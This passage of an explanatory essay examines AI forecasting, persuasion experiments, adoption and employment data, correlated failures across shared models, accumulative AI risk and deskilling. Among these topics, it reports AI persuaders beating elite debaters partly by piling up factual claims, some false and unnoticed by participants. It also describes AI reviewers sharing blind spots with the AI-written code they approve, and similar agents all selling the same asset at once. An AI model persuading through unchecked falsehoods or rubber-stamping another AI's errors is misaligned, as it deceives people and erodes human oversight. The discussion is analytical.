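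The win doesn't meet the prediction's exact terms. The Cup's questions covered many subjects besides geopolitics, including limits on building data centres, and it ranked separate entrants rather than setting an AI against a trained team with tools. Matching superforecasters also falls short of outperforming them. In a later Astral Codex Ten post, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander judged that AI equals or beats the best humans on ordinary questions, but the experts he spoke to thought it was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

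Even so, the reasoning behind the prediction has weakened. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that large amounts of computation give no decisive advantage in forecasting, unlike in chess. But Telling the Future describes speed as AI's main strength. It says a system can do research in half an hour that would take its writer a week, and that for one question Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government files.

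The prediction could also become impossible to disprove. Narayanan and Kapoor expect advances in AI to improve human forecasters too, and a human team that may use the same forecasting system it is competing against can hardly lose by much. A fair test would keep to the original wording, limiting the humans to simple tools and the questions to geopolitics. Alexander, who disagrees with the pair about most things, has found no decisive argument against this prediction and calls it "a great test case". He wants to see whether AI levels off near the best humans or keeps improving, and in mid-2026 he expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year.

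### The persuasion prediction

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who were paid to prepare and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's views 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. AI moved views 4.6 points more than they did.

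The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. The coaching produced no statistically clear improvement. The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers limited its replies to roughly human length and speed. Normally it sent replies of almost 300 words with no noticeable delay. The limits cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

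For the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited professional fundraisers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers increased giving by about 7 pence per person and the AI by about 21 pence.

AI clearly beat trained humans, and in the last experiment it got people to act, but they may not have acted against their own interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to a similar test with a £20 bonus because people often give to charity voluntarily, and the same objection applies to a test with one twentieth of the money. The results therefore don't refute the prediction as written. A proper test would require persuading people to act against their own interest, which few ethics boards would allow, so evidence may have to come from real frauds.

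When the AI was slowed to human pace, the best debaters matched it. This gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support, as one would expect this result if humans are near the limit of how persuasive an argument can be. But they also wrote in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas, and here it accounted for the whole gap between the AI and the best debaters. Campaigns that want to win will not slow their software down, so the AI would keep this advantage in practice.

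Persuasion matters more to their safety argument than to their economic one, since they think AI will be much easier to control if fears of superhuman persuasion prove unfounded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, they detected no effect on new donations. These results are reassuring about single conversations, but less so about an employee who supervises an AI system and reads its arguments every working day.

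## What adoption, output and employment data show

By late 2026 more than a billion people used ChatGPT every week, but only about one in five American firms used AI. This gap is possible because people often try AI before their employers adopt it. A firm can also adopt AI without producing more, or produce more without reorganising its work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that reorganisation to take decades.

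### People and firms using AI

OpenAI told reporters in December that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 100 million in November 2023, and more than 100 million paying customers. These are the company's own counts, reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). According to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026), ChatGPT was reaching one billion weekly users seven months later than OpenAI had projected. Weekly counts also do not distinguish someone who asks for one recipe from a programmer who uses the system all day.

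The US Census Bureau has the best long series on AI use by firms, but it changed its question partway through. It used to ask whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". Allen (2026), in the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that the share answering yes rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68 percent, in the year to September 2025, which implies a rise from just under 6 percent to just under 10. In November the Bureau began asking about AI "in any of its business functions", and by the end of the year the figure was about 18 percent. Most of that jump probably came from the new wording, so joining the two series would exaggerate how fast adoption grew. The share has risen modestly since then, to just over 21 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to a government paper cited by the trade news site TechInformed.

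Other surveys give much higher numbers, mainly because they count different things. About 57 percent of American firms have fewer than five employees, so a count of firms mostly measures very small businesses. Firms with at least 250 employees make up under 1 percent of firms but employ more than half of the workforce, and they use AI the most. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau paper, therefore also weights each firm by its number of employees. The highest figure comes from *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey of 1,719 people, mostly executives and senior managers.

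| What the figure counts | Date | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI in any business function | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | 18% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| US workers using generative AI for their job | Nov 2025 | 41% | Allen |
| US workers using it daily in the previous week | Nov 2025 | 12% | Allen |
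| US workforce at firms that have adopted AI, according to executives | Nov 2025 | 78% | Allen |
| Survey respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | May to June 2026 | Nearly 90% | Tinkoff and colleagues |

### The pace compared with electricity and the personal computer

Generative AI is clearly more widely used at work than computers were at the same age. The fairest comparison counts workers who use each technology in their jobs, starting from its first mass-market product. In 1984, three years after IBM launched its PC, about a quarter of American workers used a computer of any kind at work. Three years after the launch of ChatGPT, 41 percent used generative AI at work. Computer use at work did not reach about 56 percent until 2003, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

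Nobody surveyed workers about electricity in the 1880s, so the closest comparison is with homes. Only 3 percent of American homes had electric light 17 years after Edison began selling power. But those homes needed new wiring, while ChatGPT runs on phones and computers that people already own. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) makes this point about the web, which spread quickly in the 1990s because computers and telephone lines were already in place. Measuring AI adoption from 2022 leaves out the decades firms spent moving their work onto computers.

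Electrification was also measured by the share of factory machinery that ran on electric motors, but it is harder to find a matching figure for AI. That share showed how much of the work depended on electricity, so the AI equivalent would be the share of working time or output that depends on AI. AI has spread much faster than electricity did, but the available evidence suggests that this share is still small, and most users could still do without AI. In a November 2025 survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, 35 percent said they used AI for up to an hour a week and 29 percent said they used it for between one and five hours.

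### Revenue, profit and reorganised work

Revenue is better evidence of usefulness than a count of users because it measures what customers will pay, though it doesn't show whether they get their money's worth. The AI developers' figures are unaudited, and reports of them conflict. PYMNTS, citing The Information, reported in July that OpenAI projected $25 billion of revenue for 2026 after taking in $10 billion in 2025. In September Axios put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. Part of the gap may arise because recurring revenue projects recent income over a full year, so at a fast-growing company it exceeds what the company earns in that year.

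In the McKinsey survey, 40 percent of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said they were scaling up AI agents in at least one function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. In smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22 percent. Among all respondents, 80 percent said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37 percent credited it with any contribution to operating profit, about the same as in 2025. The slow-adaptation view predicts this combination of wider use and no wider effect on profit.

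Tinkoff and colleagues also looked at the 6 percent of respondents who credited AI with at least 5 percent of operating profit and called its value significant. Nearly three quarters of them said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned how work gets done, compared with a quarter of the others. This resembles the electrification of factories, where the large gains came from rearranging the machines. But the first group had only 92 respondents, well-run companies may be better at both redesigning work and profiting from AI, and McKinsey sells advice on this kind of redesign.

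Almost a third of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product because they could build it themselves with AI coding agents, which suggests that reorganisation may come sooner. Narayanan had offered custom software as a speculative example of deep adaptation, and some firms are already trying it, though skipping one purchase is a much smaller change than replacing a software supplier.

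### From faster coding to finished software

AI's effects should appear first in software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured this output in pull requests, which are batches of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

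The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, a 2.09-fold increase. To separate AI's effect from everything else that changed, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to coworkers in the same month. Their preferred estimate was that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The gain began at about 12 percent and grew as developers used the tools more. Two stricter methods put the average gain after adoption at only about 14 and 18 percent, and neither result was statistically clear. The researchers argue that these methods mistake part of AI's growing effect for a general trend.

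The extra code doubled each reviewer's load, because the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Programmers did not have to undo changes more often, but that measure would not capture slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

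This case is difficult for the slow-adaptation view because the company handed much of its main quality check to software within a year, and Narayanan and Kapoor's account of future work relies on people doing the checking. But the company was unusually well placed to benefit, since its staff could use as much AI as they wanted, and He and colleagues treat their results as closer to an upper bound than an average. The gain was also 44 percent in code projects started since 2022 but only 12 percent in older ones, where it was not statistically significant. Old code may delay the benefits of AI much as old factories delayed those of electric motors.

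The number of pull requests doesn't show whether people get more useful software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Developers who added the newest agents to older tools saved 180 percent more sets of code changes, but worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases. In four large app stores, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The new apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

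Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a weak-link model, in which AI's output is worth little until people review it, combine it and release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and anything below 1 means that they mostly need each other. Suppose, for illustration, that the two count equally at one stage of production. Then

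output = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³)^(−1/3),

where both inputs start at 1. If AI's part grows without limit while the human part stays at 1, output rises to the cube root of 2, or about 1.26. Unlimited code would raise output by only 26 percent. That ceiling holds only while people do the later stage, and the company that He and colleagues studied was already moving review to AI. So the small rise in releases supports slow adaptation for now, but it may say little about what happens if AI takes over the remaining stages too.

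### What the growth arithmetic gives

Economists often estimate AI's effect on the whole economy with a simple formula:

productivity gain ≈ share of the economy affected × average cost saving in that share.

If AI affects 5 percent of the economy over a decade and cuts costs there by 15 percent, productivity rises by 0.75 percent in total, which is too little to notice in any one year. If it affects 40 percent and cuts costs there by 30 percent, the gain is 12 percent, or about 1.1 percent a year. People who disagree about AI and growth often disagree about how much of the economy AI will affect and how much it will cut costs there.

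Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, brought the method into the AI debate with *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), which put the gain at no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied the same year in *AI and Growth*, applying Acemoglu's framework to their own reading of the evidence. Their median estimate was about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much. Both papers came out before coding agents were in wide use, so their inputs are now old.

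In the coding results, the estimated labour saving depends heavily on whether output is measured in code changes or releases. If a developer produces 180 percent more code changes in the same time, the labour cost of each change falls by 64 percent. If the same developer publishes 30 percent more releases, the labour cost of each release falls by 23 percent. The 23 percent figure is the better one to use because releases are closer to what customers buy, but it still leaves out the price of AI. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on one coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months.

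The formula can also give too low an estimate. In 1900, it would have counted the coal saved by electric motors but missed the far larger gain from rearranging the factory. It also leaves out new products, the extra investment that follows when a technology proves profitable, and any speedup in research. People who expect AI to automate research think this last omission matters more than everything the formula includes.

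### Young workers

The clearest sign of harm to jobs is among people starting their careers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP up to June 2026 and found no widespread loss of jobs. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations, a gap that had been 15 percent a year earlier. Since November 2022, these young workers' employment had fallen by about 11 percent in the most exposed occupations and grown by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones, so that growth accounts for around half of the gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had.

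Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no similar effect in a national household survey. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike in the summer of 2026, nor did it rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. The Greek site Reporter.gr, in *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων;*, gives the rate for recent graduates as 7.3 percent, higher than a year before but within the normal range.

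Both findings could be true, because a graduate who hoped to write software but works in a shop counts as employed and does not appear in the payroll records for programmers. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau paper, partly supports this explanation. It found that graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI started out with employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 percent lower, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. A drop limited to certain subjects could also be hard to see in an unemployment rate for all graduates.

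Whether AI caused the drop is less certain. Harvard economist David Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared, and he suspects remote work is the cause. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York attributes 64 percent of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work, according to The Daily Upside's *Don’t Blame AI for College-Grad Unemployment*. Managers find it harder to train beginners they rarely meet in person. An immediate effect from ChatGPT would also be surprising, since fewer than 6 percent of firms reported using AI in production almost two years after its launch.

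Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap remains when they account for remote work and interest rates, and that it has kept widening. The gap also appears mainly in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks, which remote work alone would not explain. But they acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before AI was in wide use, and that their payroll sample shows larger gaps than national surveys do. AI is probably part of the cause by now, but these studies can't show how large a part.

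Executives have so far overestimated job losses from AI. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 percent expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14 percent said it had. Now 39 percent expect cuts in the coming year.

In May, Thompson (2026) noted in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that American economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent and radiologists' jobs and wages were still growing. He took this as support for the "normal technology" view, and these figures do count against claims that mass unemployment has already begun. But *AI 2027* also expects AI to look normal until strong AGI arrives, so it would predict much the same figures at this stage.

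## How failures spread when many services rely on the same models

If AI becomes dependable enough to serve as infrastructure, many organisations will probably rely on a few suppliers. This has partly happened already. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many applications in healthcare, finance and education are built on a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China. A fault in one of these models can affect everything built on it, and it does the most harm where people have given up the systems they used before.

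### Ten hospitals and one model

Suppose ten hospitals each use an AI tool to decide which patients need urgent care, and each tool fails on 1 percent of days. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is effectively zero. If all ten tools run on one model and fail only when it does, they all fail together on 1 percent of days, or between three and four days a year.

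The average number of failures is the same in both cases, at one every ten days, and a single hospital's records would not be enough to tell the cases apart. With independent tools, a hospital whose tool fails is nearly always the only one affected, so it can send patients to the other nine. With a shared model, failures happen on far fewer days, but they affect all ten hospitals at once, so none can help another.

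Real systems fall somewhere in between, and even a small proportion of shared failures matters. If a tenth of each tool's failures came from the shared model, all ten tools would fail together on about one day in a thousand, or roughly once every three years.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, turned this comparison into a measure. They divide the rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. A result of 1 means the failures overlap no more than they would by chance. Applied to days instead of people, the measure would be 10¹⁸ for the ten hospitals that share one model.

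The researchers tested the measure on German credit records and American census data. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same individuals more often than models trained on separate samples, even though their error rates were almost identical. The results were mixed when systems shared a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks. In the image tests, failures overlapped most among systems trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suspect that the foundation model's much broader training data kept the other systems from picking up quirks of one small dataset. Sharing a model therefore doesn't guarantee shared errors, though these experiments used far smaller models than today's.

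### Different companies, similar mistakes

A hospital that buys its tool from a different company than its neighbours do is protected against an outage at their supplier, but perhaps not against the same wrong answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different companies choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, so the number of suppliers overstates the variety among models.

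A simple formula gives a sense of how much variety remains:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of forecasters and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of any two, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of AI agents running on the same model, which makes ten such agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. When the ten traded in a simulated prediction market, they were right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70.2 percent of the time.

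*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from rival companies, on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. By the same formula, the three together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. That probably exaggerates the problem, because all forecasters, including human ones, tend to be wrong together when something unlikely happens. The training data may also have included some of the answers.

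Shared errors matter most when one AI system checks another. At the software company studied by He and colleagues, AI came to review most code changes, many of which AI had presumably helped to write. A reviewer with the same blind spots as the writer will approve the mistakes they cause. Unlike an outage, this kind of failure gives staff no reason to switch to a backup.

### Harm without a breakdown

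Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's crop if every field has the same variety. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a monoculture can do harm even without such a shock.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate ranking that an algorithm supplies to both. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked person still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas if both do their own ranking, the second firm chooses from an independent list. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either list is on average better than the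 second choice on that list, so the second firm benefits from an independent ranking even if it is no more accurate than the first firm's.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly natural conditions, a hiring algorithm can be accurate enough that each of two firms gains by using it whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people if neither used it. This loss disappears if the algorithm is nearly perfect, because the firms then hire the two best candidates.

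*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on how much monoculture could reduce overall welfare in a related hiring market. It concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there, but leaves the question open for other models of monoculture. Even if the average outcome is acceptable, some applicants may be rejected by every employer. Bommasani and colleagues note that 700 companies, including over 30 percent of the Fortune 100, relied on one vendor of hiring software, HireVue. An applicant whom such software misjudges may never find out why nobody offers an interview. Companies can, however, adjust the software or combine it with other information.

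### The outage of 3 September 2026

ChatGPT fails fairly often, but briefly. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?*, a page that tracks users' complaints, listed 22 incidents totalling about 22.5 hours of downtime in the twelve months to 3 September 2026. That day was unusual, as Walker noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026), because Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok went down at the same time as ChatGPT.

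Claude began returning errors at 6:23 a.m. Pacific time and recovered by 9:16. Grok was down for about three and a half hours from 6:30. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), a routing error kept some users out of ChatGPT from about 7:43 to 8:17, and more errors followed. Users sent the tracking site Downdetector more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT, the most in over a year, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

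If all three services were down as often as ChatGPT and failed independently, they would all be down together for about half a second a year. If each were down ten times as often, they would overlap for nine minutes a year. On 3 September, they overlapped for at least 34 minutes. The calculation is rough because many of these faults affected only some users and services may be more likely to fail on busy weekday mornings, but pure coincidence still seems unlikely.

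Two of the failures may have had the same cause. SpaceXAI traced Grok's outage to its data centre in Memphis and apologised to unnamed "compute partners". ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* reported that Anthropic had rented all the capacity of one SpaceX data centre. Anthropic blamed its own outage on an infrastructure problem, but had not said whether the two outages were connected when Engadget published *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). If they were, customers who paid for both services so that one could back up the other were relying on a single data centre.

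Some users guessed that people locked out of Claude and Grok had rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. This remains speculation, since OpenAI blamed the routing error, but overload did spread this way through the electricity grid in the 2003 blackout. A backup AI provider could be overloaded in the same way if thousands of companies switched to it at once.

The sociologist Charles Perrow explained in *Normal Accidents* (1984) why such chains are hard to prevent. He argued that serious accidents are to be expected in systems that are both complex, so that parts affect each other in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled, so that each failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) applies the idea to AI, noting that minor failures can combine into a disaster while every component appears to work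 as intended. Even safety devices add connections. For example, software that automatically moves a company's work to another provider protects that company, but also carries the overload to the next provider faster than a person would.

Most uses of AI were still loosely coupled by Perrow's standard in 2026. A programmer who lost Claude for three hours, for example, could usually do something else. A hospital that relied on AI to sort patients and no longer scheduled enough nurses to do it by hand would have been tightly coupled, because it could not safely wait for the service to return.

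### Backups, banks and insurers

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) gives two reasons to expect fewer shared failures. Each big provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and most developers of AI applications keep live backups with another provider. But using several providers did not fully protect the coding tool Cursor in the September outage, because Grok and Claude were failing at the same time.

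A good backup also takes preparation. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends that financial firms choose a substitute for each model in advance. The substitute should be the next-best model from a different company at the skill the task needs, and the firm should record how much performance would drop. The substitute would also need its own security, legal and risk reviews, which nobody can complete during an outage.

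A bank can't see how many of its competitors use the same model, so its own preparations don't solve the collective problem. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has identified firms' reliance on the same models as one way AI could threaten the financial system. Britain's Critical Third Parties regime lets regulators oversee important suppliers directly, but in July 2026 the financial industry was still waiting for major AI and cloud providers to be designated.

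Supervising suppliers would not address the risk of AI agents behaving alike. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that agents built on similar models may settle on the same strategy without communicating and, for example, all sell the same asset at once. Regulators' tools for panics among human traders were not designed for failures that arise from interactions between agents.

Insurers inspected early electrical wiring because they had to pay for fires, but they may be less help with AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites a warning from Kalinich, of the insurance broker Aon, that insurers may be able to absorb one large loss but can't easily price the failure of an AI provider that hits many customers at once. A hurricane strikes one region, and its wind speed gives some idea of the damage, but a bad model update can affect customers anywhere and has no comparable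 measure of severity. If insurers respond by excluding AI losses from their policies, they will also lose their reason to inspect the systems.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulative path

So far these failures are serious but temporary. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that many such harms could together cause an existential catastrophe. She calls the usual scenario, in which a superintelligence takes over, "decisive" because a single event is enough to cause the catastrophe. In her "accumulative" alternative, which doesn't require a superintelligence, smaller harms from many AI systems weaken a society's ability to withstand harm, adapt and recover, until one shock causes a permanent collapse.

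She groups the harms under the acronym MISTER: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and the infringement of rights. Insecurity covers cyberattacks, engineered pathogens, and the difficulty of telling real evidence from fakes.

Her example is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025 and fake material has made public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and people who no longer trust what they read start to riot. Governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The figures are invented, but the order of events illustrates her point that earlier damage makes such an attack more destructive. In a society with sound banks and trusted officials, the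 same attack might have caused only a short crisis.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19, which grew from a local outbreak into a global emergency. The pandemic shows how fast and far a shock can travel, but economies and supply chains largely recovered from it, so it supports only half of her claim. Connections also let undamaged places send help to damaged ones.

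The weakest step in Kasirzadeh's argument is the claim that the collapse would be permanent. She writes of critical thresholds beyond which a society can't correct itself, but leaves evaluating them to later work and calls for simulations to refine the hypothesis. Her scenario also relies on large wars near the end. If nuclear weapons or engineered diseases made the collapse permanent, the accumulated harms would have made that outcome more likely but not been enough to cause it. She allows for a weaker version of her thesis, in which the harms add up to a catastrophe that people can recover from, and the evidence fits that version better. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that her feedback loops only make things worse, as though nobody would resist.

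### What recovery depends on

Concentration can speed up repair. When ten hospitals use the same model, one company can fix a problem for all of them at once. OpenAI fixed its routing error in about half an hour. Switching to a substitute also helps, as long as it has spare capacity and doesn't make the same mistakes. Regulators can require spare capacity and tested backups before a crisis. These are strong reasons to expect that societies would recover from even a long AI outage.

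Recovery is harder if the means of repair depend on the system that failed. The September outage took down Claude Code and Codex, which programmers use to write and fix software. This was an inconvenience because programmers could still work without them, but it would matter more if a company had nobody left who understood its systems. Similarly, a hospital can fall back on paper procedures only while enough staff remember how to use them. It can test this easily by switching the tool off for a day, on a date it has chosen, while neighbouring hospitals' tools are still running.

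## How people lose skills when machines do the work

People who hand a task to a machine get less practice at it, and their skill fades. They then become worse at noticing the machine's mistakes and slower at doing the task themselves, which gives them a reason to hand over more.

A doctor who has let a skill lapse remembers roughly what good work looks like and can probably recover it. A trainee who has always had the machine never learned the skill, and may not realise that anything is missing. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper by European transplant specialists, calls this "never-skilling". So far the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence that experienced people lose skills they already have.

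### Operators who are out of practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), mostly with examples from industrial plants. Engineers automated whatever they could and left a human operator to watch the controls and take over when something went wrong. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argued that after long periods of only watching, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Yet taking over requires more skill than usual, because the process is already going wrong.

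Monitoring is also difficult. Even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on the display, and operators keeping a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called monitoring "an impossible task" when a company has installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, who therefore has little basis for judging those decisions.

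She also saw that the problem would get worse with each generation. People who had once run plants by hand were monitoring the first automated ones, but their successors would not have that experience. Manuals could not replace it, because operators gain this kind of knowledge by using it and seeing what happens.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand briefly in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that was impossible. But simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. She concluded that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, since their operators rarely get to practise on the system itself.

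Most office work allows more time for checking than running a chemical plant does. Someone checking an AI system's report can usually take an hour over it, but it is still hard to judge a system that is normally better at the work than they are.

### A simple model of skill

Suppose a person's skill starts at 1. They lose 10 percent of it each year and regain up to 0.1 through practice, depending on how much of the work they still do by hand:

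next year's skill = 0.9 × this year's skill + 0.1 × share of work done by hand

Someone who does everything by hand stays at a skill level of 1. Someone who delegates 70 percent of the work falls to about 0.71 after five years and eventually settles at 0.3, the share they still do themselves. A beginner who starts at 0 and also delegates 70 percent climbs towards 0.3 but never exceeds it.

Now suppose people delegate more as their skill falls. If the share of work they do by hand is 0.3 times their current skill, they delegate 70 percent at first and 85 percent once their skill has halved. They never practice enough to offset what they forget, so their skill falls by 7 percent a year.

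| Years | Expert who always delegates 70% | Expert who delegates more as skill falls | Beginner who always delegates 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Eventually | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

After five years the two experts have almost the same level of skill, though the first is heading for 0.3 and the second for zero. A five-year study could measure the decline accurately without showing where it ends. If a rule made the second expert do at least 20 percent of the work by hand, their skill would level off at 0.2 instead of falling to zero.

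These numbers are invented, and real skills don't all fade at the same rate. A little well-chosen practice may also preserve more skill than the formula predicts. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) develops a fuller model in which workers choose how much effort to put in, and suggests that their choice depends on how useful they think the AI is.

### What happened to experienced doctors

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to inspect the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such a system at the end of 2021, and a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology compared colonoscopies that doctors there did without AI before and after its introduction.

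*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports that the study covered 19 doctors and 1,443 unassisted procedures, and that the share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. HMP Global Learning Network reported a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points for that 6-point drop, so the true fall could be anywhere from slight to severe.

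A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes over the same period, such as different patients or busier doctors. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, gave a similar warning in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). According to The Hospitalist, Budzyń and colleagues were surprised that detection fell most at centres where it had been highest, and took this to mean that even very skilled doctors are vulnerable. But the same pattern would be likely if some centres had started high partly by luck. The doctors may also have looked less carefully once they were used to the AI's help, which would probably be easier to reverse than a loss of ability.

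A newer trial found no such decline, but no lasting improvement either. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 percent of procedures before AI, 39.5 percent with it, and 36.3 percent after its removal. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the final rate was no better than the first. The rate for experienced doctors stayed at 27 to 28 percent throughout.

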